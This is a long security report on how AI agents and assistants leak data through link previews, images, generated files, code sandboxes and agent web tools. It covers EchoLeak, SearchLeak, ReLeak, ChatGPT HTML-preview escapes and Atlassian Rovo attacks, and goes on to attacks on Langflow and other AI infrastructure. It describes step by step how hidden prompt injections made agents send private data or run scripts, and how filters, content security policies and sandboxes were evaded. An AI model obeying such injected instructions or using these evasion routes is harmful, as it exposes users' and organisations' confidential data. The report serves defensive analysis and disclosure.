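In February 2026 PromptArmor set up AITextRisk, a public test site for people who used agents through messaging apps. If a user's agent wrote a link to the site and the app previewed it, the app's preview request appeared in a public log with any data the address contained. Users could "claim" an entry and name the agent responsible. They could also report agents whose links hadn't produced a preview. The test has since ended.

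PromptArmor presented the final results as charts. Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, a secondary account, lists these leaking pairs:

| Messaging app | Agent |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio |
| Discord | OpenClaw |
| Discord | BoltBot |
| Slack | Cursor Slackbot |
| Snapchat | SnapAI |

Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Teams with Copilot Studio and mentions Discord and "specific bots" in Slack.

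PromptArmor singled out OpenClaw on Telegram, which leaked data under the default configuration. Users can turn off Telegram previews in OpenClaw's settings, but they have to know the option exists. In March 2026, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, ThaiCERT, warned of the same danger on both Telegram and Discord in its *Warning for OpenClaw Users*.

One genuine log entry shows that a pair can leak. The number of entries is a poor measure of how often it leaks, because volunteers chose what to test and PromptArmor didn't know how many people used each pair. A popular pair would collect more entries than an obscure one even if both leaked every time. The volunteers also identified the agents themselves, and some may have made mistakes.

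Reports that a pair is safe are less reliable. A volunteer might have turned previews off months earlier and forgotten. A tester who reused the same link in Slack within half an hour might have seen no new request because Slack had cached the response.

The test also covered only the second half of the attack, whether an app fetches links written by an agent. It could not show whether a hidden instruction would make the agent write one. An agent on the list could still be hard to attack if its model usually ignores such instructions or if it never reads anything from strangers.

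### Instructions that arrive in a preview

Previews can also carry instructions into an agent. Lan and colleagues tested this, and in the simplest version of the attack, their agent contacted the attacker's server in all 30 runs when the instruction was in the page title and in 29 of 30 when it was in the page description, which readers normally never see. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

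An attacker may not need to own the page. Lan and colleagues suggest that an advertising network or a site that publishes its users' text could carry the instruction, and that some agents fetch any link mentioned in a conversation, even if nobody asked for a summary. They didn't test these routes.

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security company Imperva, describes a similar attack on a real product. When a WhatsApp user shared a contact card or map location, OpenClaw inserted the contact's name or the location's label into the text it sent to the model. Imperva's researchers put an instruction at the end of a very long contact name. The victim's screen showed only the beginning of the name, but the model received all of it, and OpenClaw downloaded and ran the researchers' harmless test script. The same method worked with a location label. An instruction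 hidden in an image failed, perhaps because the model's developers had trained it to resist that better-known trick.

OpenClaw already marked text from web pages as untrusted, but not these fields. In version 2026.4.23, its developers moved them into a separate channel for untrusted data. The researchers didn't test link previews, but a preview title is the same kind of text. A stranger writes it, the app displays it as a small part of a message, and a developer can easily forget that it came from outside.

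A preview fetcher might also let an attacker reach internal addresses. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to a machine that the attacker can't reach directly, such as an administration page open only to the local network. Any server that fetches links for strangers runs this risk unless it blocks internal addresses. The exposed machines would belong to the messaging company if Slack or Discord fetches the link, and to the company using the agent if it runs its own chat server or its agent generates previews itself.

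Lan and colleagues describe their attack as a form of SSRF in which the attacker persuades a model in ordinary language, without needing to know how to construct the request. But their agent contacted a server standing in for the attacker's, not an internal service, so the experiment isn't evidence that a preview can give an attacker access to an internal network.

Preview servers have also had serious flaws that didn't involve agents. *Link Previews* (2020), a study by Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk, reported that Instagram's servers would download a 2.6 GB linked file and that attackers could run JavaScript on those servers.

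### Who should fix it

An agent's developer can correctly argue that the agent only returned some text, and the messaging company can correctly argue that its software only previewed a link, as it has done for years.

There is a good case for holding the developer responsible, because the developer knows that a model wrote the message and what private data the model could read, while the messaging company may know neither. Rehberger presented Slack's setting for turning off an app's previews as a simple fix for developers. The CVE for Anthropic's server also attributes the fault to the developer.

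Some developers have accepted partial responsibility for preventing these leaks. OpenAI describes safeguards meant to stop an agent from leaking a user's data through a web address "when fetching resources". That wording covers pages the agent itself fetches, but it doesn't seem to cover links that the agent writes and another company's server previews.

The case against the messaging companies is that they send the preview requests and chose the default setting. Slack's robot ignores robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, partly because Slack considers it to be "acting on behalf of a human". That is reasonable when a colleague pastes a link to a news article, but not when a model writes a link on an attacker's instructions, because no human in the conversation chose the address.

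Messaging companies can also change a feature for many users at once when they have to. Mysk notes that Facebook turned off link previews in Messenger and Instagram chats for European users because the feature didn't comply with European rules. A developer, meanwhile, may have stopped maintaining the software, as with Anthropic's unmaintained server.

PromptArmor wants messaging apps to give developers control over link previews, and developers to use that control or pass the choice on to users. This divides the responsibility more evenly than Apostol suggests in reporting that PromptArmor places it largely on the messaging platforms. PromptArmor also suggests settings for individual channels, so that a company could set aside some as safe for agents.

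A messaging company can't solve the problem by inspecting links, because a URL full of stolen data may look much like a long tracking link from a newsletter. Turning off previews for every app would make some harmless apps less useful, such as a bot that posts news stories, and it wouldn't cover an agent that posts through a person's own account.

Still, link previews should probably be off by default for messages from apps. If a news bot loses its previews, its developer will notice the same day and can turn them back on. But a developer may never notice that an agent is leaking data through previews, because the chat looks normal and the request goes from the platform's server to the attacker's. Until platforms change the default, developers are in the best position to prevent the leak, and they have little excuse not to turn previews off where the platform lets them.

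## Images, HTML previews and file links that leak data in similar ways

Turning off link previews in Slack or Discord stops only one kind of leak. An agent with its own chat window may also leak data when its answer contains an image that the browser has to download, a small web page that the browser has to run, or a Word file that another service later processes. Each of these can cause an automatic request, a network request that an app or server makes without a person asking for it. In the cases below, the request starts in the agent's own product, whereas a link-preview request comes from a messaging company that only delivers the agent's messages.

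Images are the simplest case. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the browser requests it from the address the model wrote. If hidden instructions make the model put private data in that address, the request sends the data to the attacker, as a link preview does.

### EchoLeak and the domains Microsoft trusted

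Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email, calendar and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to make it leak this data, and disclosed the attack that June as EchoLeak. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attacker only had to send an email, and the employee didn't have to open it. When Copilot later retrieved the email while handling a request, the model could follow the instructions hidden in it and write an image address containing private data. The browser then sent out that data when it requested the image.

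Three protections should have prevented this:

1. A filter looked for cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. Aim's email got past it.
2. A second filter removed risky links and images. Markdown lets a writer put an address directly beside the link's text, or put it elsewhere in the document with a label that connects the two. Aim used the second form, called reference style, and the filter missed it.
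3. The browser enforced a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. Copilot's list included SharePoint and Teams, two of Microsoft's own services, and Aim used addresses on those domains to get the data out.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz, so customers had nothing to install. Aim warned that any assistant that retrieves untrusted text alongside internal data could have the same weakness. Aim was generalizing from one product, but the later cases have mostly supported the warning.

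### How Bing fetched a page that the browser would have blocked

A content security policy controls only where the browser sends requests, not what the receiving server does next. Some trusted servers fetch any address a visitor supplies, so an attacker can place their own address inside a request to one of them. The browser allows the request because it goes to a trusted domain, and the server then contacts the attacker's address.

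SearchLeak, which the data security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, used Bing in this way. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that needed one click:

1. The employee clicks a link to Copilot's search page, on a genuine Microsoft domain. The part of the address that normally holds a search query contains the attacker's instructions.
2. Copilot carries them out as if the employee had typed them. It finds an email and writes an image address that includes the subject line.
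3. The browser requests the image from Bing's search-by-image function, which accepts the address of a picture and downloads the picture to analyse it.
4. The picture's supposed address is on the attacker's site and contains the subject line. Bing requests it, and the attacker reads the log.

A subject line may not sound like much, but some services put one-time login codes there. Taler's example log entry contained one.

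Bing itself made the second request, so the browser never checked the attacker's address, and the employer's network would have recorded only a visit to Bing. If Bing had instead redirected the browser to the attacker's site, the browser would have compared the new address with its list and blocked it.

Copilot was designed to block images in its answers by wrapping any HTML (the code used to build web pages) in a block that the browser would display as plain text. But it added the wrapping only after the answer was complete, while the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already sent the image request. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

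Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak put its instructions in the link, so Copilot received them as user input. A filter that checks only retrieved emails and documents would not have checked them. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection and had already used it in January 2026 in Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical on its own severity scale, although its CVSS score was only 6.5, which is medium. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the low score to the attack needing a click, and corrects another report that had given the score as 7.5. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, a network attack that needs no account and harms only confidentiality scores 6.5 if the victim has to act and 7.5 if not. That one-point reduction seems too large when the link leads to a real Microsoft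 page.

### Three more ways out of Copilot

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research team is now called Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more zero-click exploit chains against Copilot. Like EchoLeak, all three begin with an email that nobody has to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection filter failed to stop any of them.

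The first chain (CVE-2026-124115) combined EchoLeak's malicious email with SearchLeak's method of sending data out. Copilot wrote an image address containing private data, the browser loaded the image through Bing, and Bing passed the data to the attacker. SearchLeak had needed a click only to deliver its instructions, so putting them in an email removed the need for a click.

In the second chain (CVE-2026-124132), Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address. OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services, process new documents in the background, and Microsoft's servers requested the link during that processing. This resembles a link preview because a server fetches an address that nobody has clicked, but the link is in a file instead of a message.

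*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in this chain the data leaked between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file. The delay makes the leak harder for a user to notice. Closing the chat window, which might interrupt an image request, would not have stopped it.

The third chain (CVE-2026-78501) sent data out through Copilot's code interpreter and didn't need to display anything. The interpreter runs Python programs that the model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that this sandbox has no network traffic in or out, but Cato's researchers got past the isolation and had the program send data straight to an outside server. The weakness resembles the one in Flowise's CSV Agent, where an attacker also needed the model to write a program and the sandbox to fail,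 but neither Antipov nor Faisal mentions control of the server running Copilot's sandbox.

ChatGPT's Python environment had a similar leak earlier. Its safeguards blocked direct internet access, but the security company Check Point found that data could still leave through DNS, the system that translates site names into numerical addresses, according to eSecurity Planet's *Check Point Research Reveals ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw*. A program that can't contact a site may still be able to look up its name. If the attacker runs the server that answers lookups for a domain, stolen data included in the name reaches the attacker with the lookup. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* contrasts this with ChatGPT's approved route to outside services, where the user sees the destination and the data before agreeing to send the data.

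Antipov reports that the third ReLeak flaw first had a CVSS score of 7.4, later raised to 8.6. A flaw that exposes confidential data with changed scope can score 7.4 if the attack requires user interaction and 8.6 if it doesn't. The scorer may have initially assumed that the user had to do something, but this is a guess, because other combinations of values also give 7.4.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, again making the changes on its own servers. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

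### Two flaws in ChatGPT's HTML previews

ChatGPT can turn HTML code in a conversation into a small working web page, called an HTML preview, which is unrelated to a link preview. The code may come from a stranger, so ChatGPT runs it in a sandboxed frame, a page within the page that can't read the user's cookies or contact outside sites without permission.

In November 2026 Check Point disclosed a way out of that frame. According to its explanation, quoted in The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT intercepted a preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed new windows and let them open without the sandbox's restrictions. Code in the preview could create another frame inside its own and get an unaltered copy of the function that opens windows from it. n8n's expression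 filter had a similar gap. It replaced a dangerous object with a harmless one but left the original where Çelik could reach it.

Once outside the sandbox, the attacker's page could send out data from the chat even if the user had turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. The setting doesn't keep injected instructions out of what ChatGPT reads, according to OpenAI's description (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI Help*). An attacker who can evade the limit on requests therefore defeats the most important protection. The attacker could also use the new window to show a fake ChatGPT update and trick the user into installing malware.

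The malicious content could come from a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a custom version of ChatGPT. In the desktop app, which 송 (2026) identifies as ChatGPT Classic in *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*, the theft needed no click. The flaw wasn't limited to the app, but browsers usually block windows that open without a click, which is probably why Check Point tied the zero-click version to the app. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, seven weeks before the details came out.

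Parameter Labs, another group of security researchers, found a more damaging flaw in the same component that October. In *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026), an attacker creates a conversation, publishes it with ChatGPT's normal sharing feature and sends the victim the link. When the victim opens it, the attacker's code runs inside their signed-in session.

The attack moved from the preview into the main page through MathLive, a library for mathematical notation that ChatGPT loaded if a conversation contained an interactive graph. O’Shei (2026), in *ChatGPT share links bypassed sandboxes through math embeds*, explains that MathLive accepted messages from other frames without checking who had sent them. The preview could therefore send HTML for MathLive's on-screen keyboard, and the main page would insert it. ChatGPT's content security policy blocked scripts written into the page, so attackers couldn't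 run a script directly this way, but they could add a new frame without a sandbox.

The policy did allow scripts from a few outside domains, including YouTube. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) describes how a YouTube address could return JavaScript that the attacker had supplied in the request. ChatGPT's page ran the code because it came from YouTube. SearchLeak used Bing to send data from a trusted page to an attacker, while this attack used YouTube to load an attacker's code into one. In both cases, the policy approved a whole domain because its owner was reputable, even though an outsider could control what one function on that domain did.

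Check Point told The Hacker News that these were separate vulnerabilities. The flaw it found let a preview open a window outside the sandbox, which could leak the chat. The flaw Parameter Labs found let the attacker act as the victim on chatgpt.com. Goyal's team confirmed that the code could list the victim's conversations, read one the victim had never shared, and send its contents to an outside server. Willison notes that the data could leave through an image address, which is also how EchoLeak leaked data.

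The attack was not zero-click, but accounts differ on how much the victim had to do. The Hacker News mentions one click on the preview, but adds that a block marked as previewable opens automatically. Goyal says that opening the shared link was enough.

The takeover flaw also didn't need a model to follow hidden instructions, because the attacker could publish a conversation that already contained the malicious HTML. According to O'Shei, OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, two days after disclosure. The company paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought "a bit cheap".

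### Two different attacks on Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for its business software, which includes the ticket tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes a user who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide cause Rovo to collect tickets and documents, add their contents to an address on the attacker's site and open that address with its own tool for retrieving web pages.

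The leak happened while Rovo was working, before it displayed an answer, so it is closer to the experiment by Lan and colleagues, in which the agent's own web-request tool sent out the data, than to a link preview or an image. Rovo's tool could open an address that the agent had just composed, and Rovo didn't ask the user to approve the request. If the user reopened the chat later, it showed the suggested ticket changes and no sign of the theft.

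Switching off web search for the whole organisation made no difference, because the setting disabled searching but not the tool that opens the results. This is worse than having no setting, because an administrator who used it would reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer contact the web.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, which fits the demonstration only loosely because the victim uploaded a stranger's file. The label fits better if the instructions arrive in a customer's support ticket, which PromptArmor also lists as a source. Rovo also displays Markdown images from the model's answers, which could give an attacker a second way to get data out. PromptArmor refers readers to its work on other products for complete attacks using images.

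RovoBlast, which Varonis published on 7 August after presenting it at DEF CON, starts with a crafted link. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, Rovo accepted text from the link and placed it in the victim's chat, much as Copilot's search page had done in SearchLeak. The victim only had to click the link, and Rovo gave no warning. The attacker didn't need to know the victim's organisation, because Atlassian filled in the user's default one if the link left it blank. Rovo's research agent, which can browse websites by itself, then collected internal material and posted it where the attacker could read it.

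Both attacks use Rovo's ability to reach the web, but they need different fixes. Stopping Rovo from accepting prompts from links would block RovoBlast, but instructions in an uploaded file would still work. Atlassian has fixed RovoBlast. PromptArmor reported the file attack on 23 May and received a case number and thanks, but heard nothing more despite following up for over two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its finding.

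### Cato's complaint and the record of fixes

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and benefits if people believe Copilot needs outside protection, so its claim deserves some checking.

Microsoft has a reasonably good record on repairs. It fixed EchoLeak in about four months and Reprompt in about five. Cato's reports arrived over three weeks, so the times for those fixes are ranges, 28 to 50 days for the code interpreter and 83 to 109 days for the other two. The fixes reached every customer at once, and none of the four disclosures came with evidence of a real victim. OpenAI fixed the account takeover faster, in two days. Atlassian is the exception because it has been silent on the Rovo finding, though that is not evidence about Copilot.

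But these times measure how quickly a company fixes a flaw after someone reports it, while Cato's complaint is about why the flaws keep appearing. The Bing route is the best evidence for that complaint. Varonis published it in June 2026, and Cato could still use it when it reported its findings between late July and late August. Taler had stressed that SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could stop that attack by removing any one. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft classified SearchLeak as command injection, which suggests that Microsoft saw the fault in Copilot's handling of the link. A repair there would have stopped SearchLeak but left the Bing route open to other attacks. That repair may have seemed sufficient in June, although EchoLeak had already shown that instructions could arrive by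 email without a click.

The injection filter's failures also support Cato's argument. The filter missed Aim's email in 2025 and the emails in all three chains in 2026, so a determined attacker could still evade it more than a year after EchoLeak became public. These results don't show how many ordinary attacks the filter blocks, because Cato's researchers were looking for messages that would get through.

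Researchers found other leaks in Microsoft's assistants in 2026. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) describes CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301, scored 8.8), which combined automatic execution of a prompt, data theft and lasting changes to Copilot's memory. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) explains how ChatMate used a malicious document to give the attacker a live channel into the victim's session. The attacker could read each answer before deciding what to ask next, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to write the instructions in advance. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports that a malicious add-on opened a similar channel in another Copilot product.

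As with OpenClaw, a longer list of flaws may only mean that researchers are searching more closely. Antipov reports that Cato's team used AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, so finding a flaw probably takes less work than it did in 2025. EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak came out over about a year, and Reprompt attacked the consumer product. The Next Web therefore goes further than the evidence when it writes that there were three disclosures in six months, each bypassing protections from the previous fix.

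Copilot has also gained the ability to create files and run code, which two of the three ReLeak chains used. Even a perfect fix for EchoLeak would not have stopped those two. This partly excuses Microsoft, since new features bring new mistakes, but the company chose to add more ways for data to leave while its filter couldn't reliably keep hostile instructions out.

Cato is therefore right about prevention, at least for Copilot, but its complaint would be unfair if applied to how Microsoft and OpenAI respond to reports. Microsoft could have made real progress by stopping Bing from relaying Copilot's images in June, whatever the source of the instructions, or by checking each new feature's outgoing requests before release.

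### The leaks compared

In the table, a click means a click on a link. It doesn't count ordinary use, such as asking Copilot a question.

| Leak | What carried the data | Who made the request | Click needed? | Which protection failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An image address | The user's browser, through SharePoint or Teams | No | The injection filter, the link and image filter, and the list of trusted domains |
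| SearchLeak | An image address | The browser, then Bing | Yes | The wrapping of HTML, which came too late, and the list of trusted domains |
| ReLeak: images | An image address | The browser, then Bing | No | The injection filter and the list of trusted domains |
| ReLeak: files | A link in a generated document | Microsoft's servers | No | The injection filter |
| ReLeak: code | A direct network request | A program in Copilot's code interpreter | No | The injection filter and the sandbox's network isolation |
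| ChatGPT window flaw (Check Point) | A window outside the sandbox | The desktop app or the browser | Not in the desktop app | The preview's sandbox and Lockdown Mode |
| ChatGPT account takeover (Parameter Labs) | An image address, for example | The victim's browser | Yes | The separation of preview and main page, and the list of trusted domains |
| Rovo (PromptArmor) | A web address that the agent composed | Rovo's tool for opening web pages | No | The web search setting |
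| RovoBlast | Material posted to an outside site | Rovo's research agent | Yes | Rovo's guardrails against untrusted prompts |

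## Evidence of attacks on real systems

Researchers found the leaks in Copilot, ChatGPT and Rovo by testing the products themselves. Attackers, meanwhile, have been exploiting AI workflow platforms, Langflow above all. Reports of these attacks often merge four different things:

- A reachable server answers requests from the internet. It may or may not be vulnerable.
- A scan is a request that finds out what software a server runs.
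- An exploitation attempt is a request that tries to use a flaw.
- A confirmed compromise is a case with evidence that the attacker got in.

Between May and July 2026, researchers ran a decoy MCP server that required no login. According to OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, about 1,000 sources reached it, 596 communicated with it using MCP, and 24 went on to exploit it. Headline figures can therefore vary widely depending on what they include, and none of these is a count of real victims because the server was a decoy.

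| Evidence | Reachable servers | Scans | Exploitation attempts | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet scans, such as those by Censys | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Decoy servers | No | Yes | Yes | Only of the decoy |
| The KEV catalogue | No | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| Incident reports | The victim's only | If logs survive | If logs survive | Yes |

An automated attacker usually can't tell a decoy from a company's machine, so a reachable company server with the same flaw probably receives requests similar to those sent to the decoy.

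### Langflow's six KEV entries

CISA had listed six Langflow flaws by 30 October 2026, The Hacker News reports. The two critical flaws that IBM published that week were not among them. The security company VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, and three of its researchers, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, give both dates for each flaw:

| Flaw | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA | Days between |
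|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 0 |

An operator who waited for CISA would have learned of one of these flaws almost four months late and another about five months late. VulnCheck's list also included six other Langflow flaws that CISA's didn't. In June, The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* called CVE-2026-5027 the third Langflow flaw exploited in 2026, but by VulnCheck's dates it was the fifth.

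VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it benefits if people think CISA's catalogue is incomplete. But the catalogue's gaps aren't limited to Langflow. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers exploited eight flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, on VulnCheck's decoys, and that CISA had listed none of the eight by 4 December. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 addresses in 23 days.

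### What the decoys recorded

VulnCheck's Langflow decoys are real copies of the software, left vulnerable on purpose. Reiter and colleagues report that attackers successfully exploited three flaws on these decoys more than 15,000 times in total. On the wider internet, VulnCheck could see only hundreds of active, vulnerable Langflow servers. If those servers get even roughly similar traffic, attackers have probably tried to exploit most of them.

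In late August, the decoys began to receive attacks using CVE-2026-0768, which lets an outsider run code through the validation endpoint. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted more than 50 detections within a few hours on 30 August, and 360 by the next day. The attackers looked for the superuser setting, OpenAI and Amazon cloud keys, and the file that holds Langflow's signing key. They also checked the size of the machine's command history, perhaps to tell a working server from a decoy. Most of the traffic came from Russia, and it hit only decoys in the UK, so the count can't be scaled up to the whole internet. CISA still hadn't listed this flaw two months later.

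CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' machines, recorded requests matching CVE-2026-33497, the flaw that exposes the signing key, from 275 IP addresses between 19 and 31 August. It warns that none of these attempts was a confirmed compromise and that the number of addresses may not match the number of attackers. Of the 251 addresses it had details for, 157 belonged to Amazon's data centres in Dublin, which suggests that a few operators were renting many servers.

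The traffic peaked on 28 August and had nearly stopped two days later. CrowdSec thinks the attackers were collecting keys to use later. If so, they can still use any signing key they stole until the operator replaces it.

By September, attempts to exploit Langflow were routine. The monitoring company GreyNoise, in a post that Intruder reproduces, reported 3,968 connection attempts for CVE-2025-3248 and 4,770 for CVE-2026-0770 in one week, alongside ordinary crawling. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) links to a count of 1,423 attempts on another flaw, CVE-2026-105740, between 19 September and 15 October. Exploiting that flaw requires an account. The attackers may have relied on automatic login to get one, or they may have sent the exploit to every server they found without checking whether it could work.

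### From disclosure to first attack

The project published its advisory on CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in public flows, at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. The first attack reached decoys run by the cloud security company Sysdig at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later. No exploit was public on GitHub at the time, so the attackers apparently worked from the advisory.

The title of Sysdig's report, *How attackers compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours* (2026), conflates an attempt with a compromise. The first requests, sent to decoy systems, were automated tests that ran a harmless command to check whether the flaw worked. Almost five hours later, an attacker began copying environment variables, which often contain keys, also from decoys.

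Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses over 48 hours. Four sent identical code within 35 minutes and probably belonged to one operator. The other two both sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. Sysdig set up its decoys a few hours after the advisory came out, so it would have missed any earlier attacks.

Other Langflow flaws took much longer to attract attacks. The advisory for CVE-2026-33497 came out on 20 March, three days after the one for CVE-2026-33017, but CrowdSec saw its first matching request on 19 August. Attacks probably began earlier, because CrowdSec had no detection rule until 3 August and VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited on 11 August. The delay still seems to have been months, even though the advisory included a one-line exploit that needed no login. For CVE-2026-0768, about seven months passed between publication and VulnCheck's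 first reported detections.

An operator therefore can't predict the delay from how easy a flaw is to exploit. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Some of that fall may be a statistical artefact, because a 2024 flaw first exploited in 2027 would raise the 2024 median but can't be in the data yet.

Public exploit modules make attacks easier for people who can't write their own exploits. Ferris reports that an October 2026 release of Metasploit added six modules for Langflow, five of them for critical code execution flaws. One of these flaws, CVE-2026-10134, has a severity score of 10.0 and can be exploited without logging in. Attackers had already been exploiting another, CVE-2026-0768, for almost two months, so anyone who waited for a public module before patching would have been vulnerable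 during that time.

### Flowise and n8n

In October 2026 the security company Sekoia reported that someone had broken into its decoy Flowise server, stolen the credentials on it, and tried to turn the server's agent into an assistant for attacking other targets.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on several kinds of agent software, including Flowise, in which attackers injected a prompt to make the agent run a system command. The command looked up a name on the attacker's domain, so the attacker could tell from the lookup that the command had run. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection because the attacker never sees the agent's reply. The report is rare evidence that attackers, not only researchers, use prompts to run code. However, Wiz didn't capture the prompts and inferred them from the commands that the servers ran.

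Wiz lists Flowise and Langflow among the tools that ship without a login requirement, so an attacker may not need a flaw to attack them. An attack on a Flowise server therefore doesn't necessarily confirm that anyone has exploited a particular Flowise CVE. Wiz doesn't connect the prompts to CVE-2026-70477, the CSV Agent flaw, or to any other Flowise vulnerability.

The evidence for n8n is less specific. There were no known attacks using Ni8mare when Cyera disclosed it in January 2026, but there may have been attacks in the eleven months since. Sysdig names n8n as a platform that attackers increasingly target, but its measurements are of Langflow. Operators should check for each n8n CVE in the current KEV catalogue.

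### LiteLLM, Kestra and CISA's September additions

In early September 2026, CISA added seven more flaws to the catalogue, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The affected products included LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette, as well as SonicWall's network equipment, which is not specific to AI.

Kestra is a workflow tool. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers, so it can hold a key for each of them. CISA had already listed one LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in June. Wiz explains that LiteLLM let users test an MCP configuration before saving it, and ran whatever command the configuration contained. An outsider could combine this flaw with one in Starlette, a framework for building web services, to run code without logging in. According to Wiz, other researchers have linked the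 ransomware group Qilin to this exploit chain.

Microsoft had described attacks on the same products a few days before CISA's additions. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) covers exploitation of LiteLLM, theft of credentials and cryptocurrency mining. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit AI Infrastructure to Steal API Keys* identifies the other two targets in Microsoft's research as Kestra and RAGFlow, a document retrieval tool. The attackers got into the three products by different routes but then did much the same things in each.

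### Keys, cloud accounts and computing power

Two intruders with different aims broke into VulnCheck's Langflow decoys. One first gained control on 20 May 2026 through CVE-2026-5027, which lets an attacker write files anywhere on the server. Over the next ten days, the intruder installed a remote access tool and ran a program that collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. VulnCheck's timeline lists an investigation on 8 June, 19 days after the break-in. VulnCheck may have been willing to let the intruder continue, but an ordinary company could easily take as long to notice.

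The other intruder exploited CVE-2025-3248 more than a year after the fix and started mining cryptocurrency five weeks later. The intruder then switched off the system's audit log and used the server to look for more targets. Mining earns the attacker money from the victim's computing power, even if the server holds no secrets.

Keys for AI models are valuable for a similar reason. Someone with a stolen key can run models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. On 3 September, according to ai.rud.is (2026), an attacker took a planted Amazon credential and tried it ten seconds later on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Amazon refused the request. The attacker had chosen the cheapest model in its family, which suggests they were more interested in volume or resale than in what the model could do. Attackers also stole three credentials on the decoy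 MCP server that they later tried on a live Amazon account, in two cases trying to run models.

These attackers knew the products they targeted. Wiz saw them read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because the key wasn't in any file. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid mining software in a folder named like the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

### A campaign run by AI agents

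Some attackers now leave much of their work to AI agents. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models carry out security tests. Its agents searched the code-sharing site GitHub for secrets that developers had published by mistake. The secrets belonged to OAuth applications, which are programs that an organisation has authorised to use its data. The agents then used the secrets to act as those applications inside the organisations. Jones's *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (2026) notes that the attackers also used stolen credentials to reach the compromised companies' customers.

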